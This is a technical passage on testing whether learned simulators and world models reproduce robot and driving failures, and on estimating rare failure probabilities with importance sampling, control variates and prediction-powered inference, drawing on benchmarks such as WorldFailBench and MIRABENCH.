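Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, analyses this inflation for the average size of extreme losses, and finds that Wasserstein sets are especially conservative when the original tail is light. Deo's alternative extrapolates the tail from moderately rare losses, for which there are enough data, and allows only distributions whose tails are no heavier than the extrapolated one. In tests on fire-insurance losses and stock returns, this avoided most of the inflation. The tighter bound assumes that the shape of the extreme tail can be inferred from moderately rare losses. That is reasonable for a failure that becomes gradually more likely as conditions get worse. The method would miss the storm in the running example, because no milder version of it occurs.

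Birrell and colleagues call the set of alternatives a modelling choice and treat each set as a stress test for one kind of error, so a tester who reports such a bound should also name the set. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) makes the choice more explicit by using a divergence for ordinary events and separate probability limits for rare ones. If none of the 10,000 recorded episodes contains a storm, the rule of three gives a limit of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ on the storm's probability. The upper bound on the failure probability is then at least 300 times the simulator's estimate, and only more evidence from outside the simulator can lower it.

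## Testing whether a learned simulator reproduces failures

The most direct evidence from outside the simulator comes from running the same policies in the learned simulator and the reference system and comparing how they fail. Testers start both sets of rollouts from the same conditions and normally include some weak policies, because a policy that almost never fails produces too few failures to compare.

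### What to compare

Tests of this kind often report only the correlation between success rates across policies, or whether the policies rank in the same order. That may be enough for choosing between two policies, but it doesn't show whether the simulator's failure rates are accurate. If three policies fail in 40%, 20% and 10% of rollouts in the reference system, and in 4%, 2% and 1% of rollouts in the learned simulator, the ranking is right and the correlation is perfect, but every simulated failure rate is ten times too low. Comparing the success rates directly is not much better for good policies, because large relative errors in the failure rate barely change the success rate. Success rates of 99% and 99.9% differ by less than one percentage point, but the failure rates differ tenfold.

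A learned simulator can also match the real failure rate while producing different failures. In an illustration from *WorldFailBench*, a real robot picks up a cloth and drops it, but in the world model the same policy tries to grasp the basket instead. Both rollouts count as failures. An engineer who saw only the simulated one would work on how the policy chooses its target, which wouldn't stop the real robot from dropping the cloth.

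A fuller test therefore compares the kinds of failure, the stage of the task at which they happen, and the conditions under which a policy that usually succeeds starts to fail. It also needs a baseline, since two batches of rollouts from the same system differ by chance. The simplest baseline is the difference between two batches from the reference system.

### Kinds, stages and conditions of failure

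*WorldFailBench*, published in October 2026, applies these comparisons to seven world models. Its main reference is RoboTwin, a physics simulator of two-armed robots, in which each of five policies was run 50 times on each of 20 tasks. Experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as losing grip on the right one. They also recorded the stage at which each attempt failed.

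| Comparison with the reference | Seven world models | Reference run again |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Total error in how often each stage fails (from 0 to 2) | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of stage failure rates across policies | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |

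The stage error adds up the differences over all stages. A simulator would score 0.63 if, for example, it moved the failures in about 32% of all rollouts to a different stage. In one block-sorting task, 66% of a policy's reference rollouts failed while grasping the small block and 16% failed while placing it. In DreamDojo, one of the seven world models, the corresponding rates were 6% and 46%.

Agreement on success did not predict agreement on stages. DW05 had the highest success-rate correlation but a stage correlation of only 0.05. Some of the measured error comes from the labels, but the two experts initially disagreed on only 8% of failures, too few to explain errors of 16 to 34 points.

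To find where failure begins, the researchers moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and ran each policy ten times per setting. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the reference rates again with new seeds so that chance would not exaggerate the differences. They compared seven world models on each pair, and the models underestimated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

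The world models may blur these boundaries, or they may have sharp boundaries in the wrong places. The 95.2% figure does not distinguish between the two, because the researchers chose the pairs by where the reference changes. A model with an equally sharp drop between −80° and −100° would predict no change between −60° and −80°, and would count as understating the change there.

A misplaced boundary is still serious when failures are rare. In the earlier example, where failure needs a disturbance 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, a simulator that put the boundary at 5.25 would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of about 13, and a test at common settings might barely detect the shift.

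### Optimism bias

One likely reason why robot world models predict success for actions that should fail is that their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. An image of a gripper next to a cup is then strong evidence that the gripper will soon be holding the cup. A model can predict most of its training videos well from that first image while paying little attention to the actions. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, call the resulting error optimism bias and define it as

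$$\text{OB} = \Pr\left(\text{simulated rollout shows success} \mid \text{the actions should lead to failure}\right).$$

The test takes a sequence of actions that succeeds and alters it so that it should fail, while keeping the opening image the same. The six alterations are too little grip force, releasing the object early, letting it slip while carrying it, unsteady contact, tilting the wrist, and overshooting on the approach. A vision-language model then judges seven frames from late in the generated video, and the majority verdict is taken as the result.

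The May 2026 benchmark covers 12 versions of world models, nine of which are in the table. "Failures preserved" is 100% minus the optimism bias, so higher is better.

| World model | Input | Tasks completed with normal actions | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Motor commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, after training on GR-1 robot data | Motor commands | 92% | 23.1% |
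| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | Motor commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same, after training on GR-1 robot data | Motor commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2 billion parameters | Motor commands | 68% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion parameters | Motor commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

The models that take text did better overall, but their input described the failure in words. Most robot policies output motor commands, so the first six rows matter more for testing them, and each of those models preserved fewer than half of the failures. Larger models did no better. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations made the smaller DreamDojo much better at normal tasks but worse at preserving failures.

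Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model and a margin of error of 10 to 16 points. Yang and colleagues also infer from basic physics that the altered actions fail, without running them in a reference system. Some of these actions might succeed, since a slightly weaker grip might still hold an object.

The larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks with normal actions, yet its optimism bias implies success in 87% of rollouts that should fail. One explanation is that the judge compares the altered rollout with the normal one, and a model that ignores the alteration produces nearly the same video both times. The optimism bias would then partly measure whether the model responds to the actions at all, which testers also need to know.

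A tester can't use these percentages to correct an estimated failure probability, because the missed failures are unlikely to be random, as with a video judge, and the six alterations are not a sample of the failures a given policy would have under $p$.

### A simulator trained without falls

Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator, finished in November 2026, shows how far off a simulator's failure rate can be when its training data contain no failures. The public recording has 10,000 rows, covering ten 20-second episodes of a simulated robot trotting on flat ground.

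The policies described earlier that almost never fell in the learned simulator but always fell in a physics simulator came from three rebuilt copies, each with a single prediction network. At most one of 512 episodes (0.2%) in these copies ended in a fall, compared with all 80 episodes in Singh's hand-built physics simulator.

Some of this gap arose because the policies had learned to exploit simulator errors during training. But the simulators also missed falls that were already under way. When Singh gave them the true history up to less than 0.2 seconds before a fall, they predicted it in only 0 to 12% of cases. The network used to detect falls had learned from a recording in which every example was labelled as not fallen. A tester could instead calculate the body's tilt from the predicted direction of gravity, but this would help only if the simulated robot tips over when the real one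 would.

A second design erred in the other direction. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five output heads and penalised policies for entering states where the heads disagreed. This simulator predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17, a third of a second after the start. In the physics simulator, one of the two policies trained in this learned simulator fell every time, and the other stood still and never fell. Both designs were trained on the same recording, so the recording did not determine how often the simulated robot fell.

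Learned simulators trained on more varied data still misrepresented how often a policy fell. Singh generated six million steps in the physics simulator, including runs by poor policies and random movements, and trained new simulators on them. He tested these with the original developers' policy, which was trained elsewhere and so could not have learned to exploit their errors. It fell in 1 of 80 episodes in the physics simulator, but in 23% of episodes in one new simulator and 39% in another that had trained for twice as long.

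The second of these predicted the robot's state 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead more accurately than the developers' simulator did. However, the policy never fell in the developers' simulator, so low prediction error on recorded motion did not indicate a realistic fall rate. Singh attributes part of the problem to having scaled the state variables differently from the developers and trained on only a fraction of the available data.

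Running a policy whose behaviour is already known is an easy way to check for this kind of error. Singh also used this check to rank 19 versions of the developers' simulator by how well policies trained in them walked, and it ranked them much better than prediction error did. All 19 descend from the simulator in which the known policy was trained, so the check may mostly have measured how much each version differed from the original.

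In the developers' simulator, the spread among the five heads, which measures the simulator's uncertainty, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error after 100 steps, so it can help testers decide which rollouts to check. But the spread is far too small to serve as an error bar. Even the 4.6% coverage reported earlier may overstate its coverage on new episodes, because the developers may have trained the simulator on the same episodes used to measure it.

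The shortfall also grows along the rollout. The spread would have to be 6.6 times larger to cover 68% of outcomes after one step, and 31 times larger after 100. The heads share 89% of their parameters and all receive the same averaged prediction as input at every step, so their predictions have little chance to diverge. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

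Rescaling the spread separately for each prediction length brought coverage at one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of the target. After 100 steps, however, the range within two standard deviations still covered only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Estimates of rare failure probabilities depend on the tails of the distribution, where these errors fall.

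The audit covers one robot with one gait and uses simulated recordings and a home-made physics simulator as the reference. Singh worked alone, with AI assistance, and no independent group has repeated the results. The audit is good evidence that these errors can happen, but it doesn't show how common they are in other learned simulators.

### Training on failures

There is some good evidence that adding the missing failures to the training data helps. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 hours of data by letting a robot arm play with objects. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on the scene, such as pushing or stacking something, and an existing policy attempted them. The proposals deliberately included unusual wording, which made the policy behave less predictably. The recordings contain many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

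They compared world models trained on six hours of this play with ones trained on six hours of human demonstrations. By a standard measure of image error, the models trained on play had only 2% lower error on videos of successful manipulation, but 8% to 18% lower error on missed grasps, slides, slips, deformations and collisions. Testing on successful rollouts alone would have shown almost no difference between the two sets of models.

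Yin and colleagues then ran 18 policies 20 times each on the real robot and 50 times each in the world model. The real and predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88. For several policies, they also compared how often each kind of failure occurred, and the predicted and real distributions broadly matched. World models trained on demonstrations often showed a success where the real robot had failed.

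The true agreement may be higher than 0.88. With 20 trials, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and this noise lowers the correlation even if the simulator is perfect. But the 18 policies ranged widely in quality and covered several tasks, which tends to raise the correlation. *WorldFailBench* calculates correlations among only five policies within one task at a time, so its much lower figures are not directly comparable. A constant error in the failure rates would not change the correlation, as in the example of the three policies above.

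Variety in the training data was not enough by itself. Yin and colleagues also trained a model on six hours of human play, in which a person moved the objects around freely by remote control. This model was the worst at predicting policy performance and often produced blurry video. They suggest that the person's movements were too unlike those of the policies under test.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a world model about failed actions without recording any new ones. They changed where the gripper ended up in recorded movements, so that it might miss the object, and had the model generate the result. No real video of these altered movements exists for comparison, but some errors are visible without one, such as an object that rises with a gripper that never touched it. They trained a second model on human labels of such defects and used its scores to improve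 the world model by reinforcement learning. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with a defective interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

To test whether the finished model predicts outcomes correctly, they ran four policies on three RoboTwin tasks, 240 episodes in all, and replayed the recorded actions in two world models. Human judges then decided whether each video showed a success, without knowing which model had made it.

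| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Average bias in success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |

DreamTrue made fewer than half as many false successes as Ctrl-World, an earlier model from another group. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on altered movements. DreamTrue got the outcome wrong in 23 episodes, but its bias is close to zero because the 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancel. The test replayed fixed actions, so it didn't measure errors that arise when a policy reacts to the generated images.

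Researchers can't crash cars on public roads to collect data, but they can get examples of dangerous driving from a hand-built simulator. *ReSim*, by Yang, Chitta and colleagues, combined about four million clips of real driving with 88,000 from the simulator CARLA. In some of the CARLA clips, a program picked steering angles and speeds at random, so the car left the road or hit things. The model learns what roads look like from the real clips and what happens after bad driving from the CARLA clips.

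The added CARLA clips, about 2% of the total, improved predictions even for ordinary driving. On real scenes from a dataset the model had not trained on, the trajectory difference between the commanded path and the path in the generated video fell from 1.18 to 0.86. Yang and colleagues also used the model to choose between two driving policies in 300 difficult scenes where one failed and the other succeeded. The chosen policies scored 74.1 out of 100 when the model was trained with the CARLA clips and 69.7 without them, compared with 94.2 for always choosing correctly. People who compared different models' videos of dangerous actions preferred ReSim's for realism and for following the commanded path. The main results do not compare simulated crash rates with real ones.

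Training on more crashes than occur naturally need not be a problem for estimating $\mu$ if the dangerous actions come from the policy under test, because the policy determines how often they occur and the simulator only has to get their consequences right. But if the simulator also generates the other drivers, training it on too many examples of them swerving will make them swerve too often in simulation, unless the tester can correct their behaviour to match $p$.

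### Crash rates in traffic

Traffic models can be tested against much rarer failures than models of robot arms can, because police records cover crashes over years of driving. A research recording of a few hours would probably contain no crashes. The 2023 paper on NeuralNDE, a learned model of urban traffic, compares the rate, type and severity of the model's crashes with real data and reports close agreement. It reports the same for near misses and for ordinary quantities such as speed and following distance.

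Comparing a simulator's crash rate with real crash records is a more demanding test than checking whether its trajectories look realistic. But NeuralNDE contains components designed to make dangerous events occur at realistic frequencies. If developers use crash records to set those frequencies, a matching crash rate shows mainly that the adjustment worked. Tuning the model on one set of roads and comparing its crash rate with records from another would provide stronger evidence.

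Crash records also have limits. A crash rate estimated from 16 recorded crashes at a junction has a standard error of 25%, and minor collisions often go unreported. The records also describe crashes among human drivers, whereas testing an autonomous car in the model requires knowing how people respond to that car, which may brake earlier or wait longer than they expect. A traffic model could therefore reproduce the human crash rate exactly and still mispredict the crashes that the new policy would cause.

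### From common failures to rare ones

Except for the traffic comparison, all of these tests concern failures that happen in at least a few percent of rollouts. The table gives the number of reference rollouts, $n$, used in each comparison. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability if none of those rollouts had failed. The exact bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which the rule of three approximates.

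| Test | Reference rollouts per comparison | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | 80 per policy | 3.7% |
| *WorldFailBench* | 50 per policy and task | 5.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | 20 per policy | 13.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 10 per policy, task and visual setting | 25.9% |

Tests of this size can show that an estimate of $10^{-6}$ is unreliable. DreamTrue, one of the better models, simulated 11 of 96 successes as failures. If it made this error at the same rate for a policy that fails once in a million real rollouts, the simulated failure rate would be about 11%, more than 100,000 times too high. If a simulator turns most missed grasps into successes, there is also no reason to trust how it simulates rarer contact errors.

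Good results on the same tests cannot confirm such an estimate. In the running example, a tester could run the policy 10,000 times each in the reference system and the learned simulator. If both had a crash probability of $10^{-6}$ per run, there would be about a 98% chance of seeing no crashes in either. If the simulator could not produce the crash at all, that chance would be about 99%, so the test could hardly distinguish the two simulators.

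Testers can get more failures by using weaker policies, but these failures may be of a different kind. *WorldFailBench* includes policies fine-tuned on only a fifth or a half of the usual data, and Yin and colleagues varied both the amount and the quality of the demonstrations. A half-trained policy may drop a block because it grips badly, whereas a fully trained one may drop it only when an unusual surface coincides with a camera fault. In the parking study described earlier, the finished policy no longer failed in most of the episodes where it had failed during training. Good agreement on the failures of weak policies is therefore evidence that the simulator handles failure well in general, but the tester has to argue separately that it also reproduces the rare failures.

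A direct comparison at the target rate would take far more reference rollouts than any of these tests used. To measure a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ to within a factor of two with 95% confidence, the tester needs about eight failures. That takes about eight million rollouts in the reference system, which would make the simulator's estimate unnecessary.

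## Correcting the estimate with runs outside the simulator

Few testers can run a policy eight million times in the reference system, but many can run it a few hundred or a few thousand times. These runs are far more useful if the tester chooses which disturbances to try with the learned simulator and takes the outcomes from the reference system. Simulator errors can then lead to a poor choice of tests, but they can't change the outcomes.

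### Importance sampling across two systems

Engineers had a similar problem long before learned simulators, because an accurate model of a bridge or a wing can take too much computation to run thousands of times. Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Multifidelity Importance Sampling*, paired such a model with a rough but fast one. To test a control policy this way, the learned simulator serves as the fast model and the reference system as the accurate one. The method, which Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*, also derive, then works as follows:

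1. Draw many disturbance sequences from $p$ and run the policy on them in the learned simulator.
2. Fit a proposal $q$ to the sequences that failed, for example a mixture of normal distributions.
3. Draw $N$ new sequences from $q$ and run the policy on them in the reference system.
4. Add up the weights $p/q$ of the runs that failed there, and divide by $N$.

If failures are too rare for step 1, the tester can build $q$ with the cross-entropy method or another of the methods described earlier, still using only the simulator. The estimate is

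$$\hat\mu = \frac{w(\mathbf{x}_1)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{x}_1) \in F\} + \dots + w(\mathbf{x}_N)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{x}_N) \in F\}}{N},$$

where $w = p/q$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the course of events in the reference system. This is the earlier estimator with outcomes from a different system, so by the same calculation its expected value is $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The simulator affects only $q$, which cancels. If the tester took the outcomes in step 3 from the simulator instead, the result would be an estimate of $\mu_{\text{sim}}$.

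As before, $q$ must be able to produce every failure that is possible under $p$, but these are now failures of the reference system. The tester doesn't know which sequences cause them, so it is safest to keep $q$ positive wherever $p$ is. If $q$ meets this support condition, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is.

The 2016 paper reports speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over importance sampling that uses only the accurate model. Much of the work in importance sampling goes into finding the proposal, which the paper's method does without running the accurate model.

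### A simulator that ignores slippery roads

Suppose the learned simulator in the running example ignores slippery patches and shows a crash whenever the front car brakes hard while the camera drops frames. Its failure probability is $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the true value. A proposal fitted to its crashes raises the probability of each of those two events to, say, 0.5. It leaves the probability of slippery patches at 0.01, because they are no more common in simulated crashes than on other trips.

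The tester now runs 1,000 trips from this proposal in the reference system, where a crash still needs all three events. The probability of a crash per run is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.0025$, so about 2.5 runs crash. Each has weight $0.02 \times 0.02 \times 1 = 4 \times 10^{-4}$, and the estimate is on average

$$\frac{2.5 \times 4 \times 10^{-4}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

This is the correct value, but its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{2.5} \approx 63\%$, and there is an 8% chance of seeing no crash. The next table shows how the result depends on the proposal's probability of slippery patches, with the other two events' probabilities held at 0.5.

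| Probability of a patch | Expected crashes in 1,000 runs | Weight of a crash | Relative error | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 8% | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 63% | 8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 630% | 97.5% |
| 0 | 0 | None | Estimate is always zero | 100% |

In the second row, simulator error has become sampling error, which more runs will reduce. A tester who sees two or three crashes knows that the estimate is rough. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 million reference runs for the same precision.

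The third row could arise if the simulator wrongly showed that slippery roads prevent crashes, perhaps because recorded drivers slow down on them. The estimator is still unbiased, but it returns zero in 97.5% of experiments and at least 40 times the true value in the rest. In the last row, the support condition fails, so no number of runs will help. Outcomes from the reference system therefore reveal the error only if the proposal produces the real failures often enough for some to appear.

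### How accurate the simulator needs to be

Alsup and Peherstorfer (2021), in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs*, measure how much a poor proposal wastes. They use the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the distribution the tester would ideally sample from and the proposal. With $N$ runs, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{N}{1 + \chi^2}.$$

When estimating a failure probability, the ideal distribution is $p$ restricted to the failures of the reference system. In the running example, $1 + \chi^2$ is then 8 if the proposal gives slippery patches a probability of 0.5 and 400 if it leaves them at 0.01. A thousand runs are therefore equivalent to 125 crashes in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

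The tester can therefore spend effort either on a better simulator or on more reference runs. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 700 runs with the better proposal and 39,900 with the worse one. If recording enough slippery roads to fix the simulator takes as much effort as 5,000 reference runs, fixing it is worthwhile at that accuracy. If an error of 63% is acceptable, it takes less effort to keep the simulator as it is and do 1,000 runs. In Alsup and Peherstorfer's examples, the best trade-off used a fast model that was less accurate than the one engineers would normally build to replace the accurate model, and it made the calculation up to ten times faster.

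A proposal fitted tightly to the simulated failures can come close to breaking the support condition. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, avoid this by reweighting $p$ instead of fitting a new distribution:

$$q(\mathbf{x}) \propto p(\mathbf{x})\,\exp\left(-\ell \tanh h(\mathbf{x})\right).$$

Here $h$ is the fast model's score, which is negative for failures, and $\ell$ sets how strongly the proposal $q$ favours them. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, $q$ is positive wherever $p$ is, and the largest weight is at most $e^{2\ell}$ times the smallest. A disturbance that the simulator leaves out, like the slippery patch, keeps its nominal probability under $q$ if it is independent of the other disturbances.

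They find that the variance grows with the probability of failures the fast model misses, because those failures get large weights. It also grows if the fast model predicts failure too widely, since many accurate runs then go to harmless cases. Their upper bound on the variance shows which errors do harm, but it is never lower than the variance of plain sampling, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

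Choosing $\ell$ is harder when failures are rare. One of their two procedures uses pilot runs of the accurate model, but if $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is $10^{-6}$, 100 pilot runs have a 99.99% chance of containing no failure. In that case, they recommend choosing $\ell$ from the fast model alone. Most of their tests have failure probabilities between 1% and 5%, and one uses a trained neural network as the fast model of heat flow. The tests therefore provide little evidence about learned simulators and very rare failures.

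The 2018 survey also describes methods that run the accurate model only when the fast one predicts a close call. If a simulator's predicted gap is never wrong by more than a metre, the tester can accept every prediction outside that margin and check only those within it. This saves many runs, but it works only if the simulator's error is limited. The simulator that ignores slippery roads would predict a comfortable gap on some trips where the real gap was small, and the tester would never check them.

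### Correcting the simulator's estimate

Multifidelity importance sampling ignores the simulated outcomes once the tester has built the proposal. If the simulator is mostly right, that wastes information. The alternative is to start from the simulator's estimate and use reference runs only to measure how wrong it is. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use

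$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j)\,I_{\text{sim}}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\left[I_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{x}_i) - I_{\text{sim}}(\mathbf{x}_i)\right],$$

where $I$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is much larger than $N$. The first sum is the usual estimate inside the simulator. The second is a weighted average of disagreements. Each missed failure adds its weight, each spurious failure subtracts its weight, and a run on which the two systems agree contributes nothing.

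Suppose a better simulator represents slippery patches but misses one real crash in ten, because its training data contains no ice. With each of the three events sampled at probability 0.5, its own estimate is $0.9 \times 10^{-6}$. About 125 of 1,000 reference runs crash, and the simulator misses an average of 12.5 of these. The correction adds the missing $10^{-7}$. Only the number of missed crashes is uncertain, so the relative error falls from 8.4% to 2.8%. Without the correction, the tester would need nine times as many reference runs to reach the same precision.

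The same formula does badly with the simulator that ignores slippery roads. The simulator's own estimate is $10^{-4}$. On average, 247.5 of the 1,000 reference runs are spurious crashes, so the formula subtracts $9.9 \times 10^{-5}$. This leaves $10^{-6}$ on average, but random variation in the number of spurious crashes gives the corrected estimate a standard error of $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$. That is almost nine times the standard error from ignoring the simulated outcomes, and the estimate would be negative about 40% of the time. Renganathan and Booth prove that the correction lowers the variance unless the covariance between the simulated part and the disagreements is too negative, as it is here.

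Their full method works without a separate simulator. It fits a Gaussian process to the results of the accurate model, favours inputs where failure looks probable, runs five more and refits. A slowly shrinking share of the inputs comes from $p$, to look for failures elsewhere. The method needed very few accurate runs:

| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Runs until the estimate was accurate |
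|---|---|---|---|
| Test function, lower threshold | 2 | $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | About 100 |
| Test function, higher threshold | 2 | $9.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | About 200 |
| Bending of a beam | 4 | $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | About 75 |
| Bending and twisting of a shaft | 5 | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | Fewer than 100 |

For the shaft, plain sampling would need about 21 million runs to get within 10%.

The correction may have contributed little to these results. Renganathan and Booth describe the estimator as unbiased, but they measure the disagreements on the same runs they used to fit the Gaussian process. Their Gaussian process has no noise term, so it passes through every point in its data. It therefore agrees with the accurate model on all those runs, and the correction should be zero. If so, the results were good because the fitted model is accurate on smooth problems with few inputs. To correct a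 learned simulator, the tester needs reference runs that were not used to train it. One way to get them without wasting data is to train on half the runs, measure disagreements on the other half, and then swap the halves.

The method also requires continuous inputs and a known $p$. Gaussian processes scale poorly to many inputs, and a rollout with a disturbance at every step has hundreds of them.

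### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Robot researchers often want to estimate an ordinary success rate instead of the probability of a rare failure, and they can run perhaps 50 real trials. They can use control variates, repeating each real trial in the simulator. If the policy does unusually badly in the simulator on those trials, they were probably harder than average, so the researchers adjust the real success rate upwards.

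Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply this to cars and four-legged robots. Let $Y_i$ be the real outcome of trial $i$ and $G_i$ the simulated outcome, for $n$ paired trials, and let $G'_j$ be the outcomes of $k$ further simulated trials. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j.$$

With the best choice of $\beta$, its variance is

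$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. If $\rho = 0.9$ and simulated trials are plentiful, the variance falls to 19%, so the tester needs about a fifth as many real trials.

Prediction-powered inference is closely related. Its basic form sets $\beta = 1$, so it adds the average difference between real and simulated outcomes, called the rectifier, to the simulated average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* to test how well a robot arm picks up different objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from one photograph for a physics simulator. Each estimate combined 60 paired trials with hundreds or thousands more simulated ones. Each trial received a score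 between 0 and 1, with partial credit for grasping the object.

| Policy and test | Correlation with the simulator | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

With $\pi_0$ on four positions, the confidence interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000 additional simulated trials, although the researchers went up to 50,000. By then almost all the remaining uncertainty came from the rectifier, and only more real trials can reduce that uncertainty.

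Badithela and colleagues tested control variates with a second simulator standing in for the real world. The intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated trials grew, because the method estimates its variance from few paired trials and can underestimate it. The intervals from their own method are valid for any number of trials, provided that the paired and additional trials come from the same distribution. In the robot experiments, this is only approximately true because the additional objects came from a separate online collection. If those objects are easier to pick up, the estimate will be too high, and the paired trials won't show the error.

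Recorded data often lack matching pairs, so *X4Val* (2026) trains a model to predict the real outcome from data in several domains, then uses the model's predictions as the control variate. Choosing real trials well can also reduce the number needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next camera angle, table height or object position, with at most 100 real trials.

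All these experiments use simulators or models that people built for the purpose, and Badithela and colleagues leave video world models to future work. The earlier test of the world model DreamTrue gives a rough idea of what to expect from such models. DreamTrue showed the wrong outcome in 23 of 240 episodes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.80 between true and predicted outcomes. With $\rho^2 = 0.64$, a tester could run up to 64% fewer reference trials. The limit is 45% for Ctrl-World, the weaker model in the same comparison.

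### Why the savings vanish for rare failures

Removing the hardest starting position in the $\pi_0$ test made the policy more successful and left the simulator with little to predict. The problem gets much worse as failures become rare. If both systems fail rarely, the squared correlation between their outcomes is approximately

$$\rho^2 \approx \Pr(\text{simulated failure} \mid \text{real failure}) \times \Pr(\text{real failure} \mid \text{simulated failure}).$$

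The simulator therefore has to reproduce most of the real failures and produce few spurious ones. In the running example, the simulator that ignores slippery roads reproduces every real crash, but only one in a hundred of its crashes is real. This gives $\rho^2 \approx 0.01$, so control variates save at most 1% of the reference runs.

DreamTrue would do even worse. For a policy that fails once in a million runs, its measured error rates imply that nearly all the simulated failures would be spurious and $\rho^2$ would be below $10^{-5}$. The simulator would then save practically none of the reference trials, though it could save most of them for a mediocre policy.

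Even an excellent simulator would not reduce the number of runs needed outside it enough. At $\rho^2 = 0.99$, the tester needs a hundredth of the usual number, which is still a million runs to estimate a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ with a 10% error.

With a realistic number of runs, the tester sees no failures and can't estimate the correlation. Suppose 100 paired runs all succeed in both systems. The estimated covariance is zero, so control variates set $\beta$ to zero and return a failure probability of zero. Prediction-powered inference finds no disagreements and returns the simulator's failure rate unchanged. Both methods also understate the error if the tester estimates the variance from these runs. By the rule of three, the systems could disagree in up to 3% of runs, so the real failure probability could be up to three percentage points above the simulated one. The 100 real runs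 alone would bound the real failure probability at 3%, so adding the simulator has not improved the bound.

Luo and colleagues say in a footnote that tail metrics are not the focus of their work. Their method can work well for estimating the average of a continuous score that varies from trip to trip, such as the smallest gap. But a precise estimate of that average doesn't show how often the gap reaches zero.

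The tester can combine control variates with importance sampling by drawing the paired runs from $q$ and weighting each outcome. Failures are then common enough to measure the correlation. The residual correction above is the special case $\beta = 1$. It made large errors with the simulator that ignores slippery roads, and choosing $\beta$ from the data prevents them. The best $\beta$ in that example is about 0.01, which reduces the variance by less than 1%. The simulator is therefore useful there for choosing the tests, but its predicted outcomes barely improve the estimate.

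### Carrying a failure into a more accurate simulator

A proposal built in the learned simulator works poorly if its failures don't quite recur in the reference system. A pedestrian who steps out at just the wrong moment in one simulator may be half a second too early in another. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) adapts the backward algorithm to search for a similar failure that does occur in the more accurate simulator.

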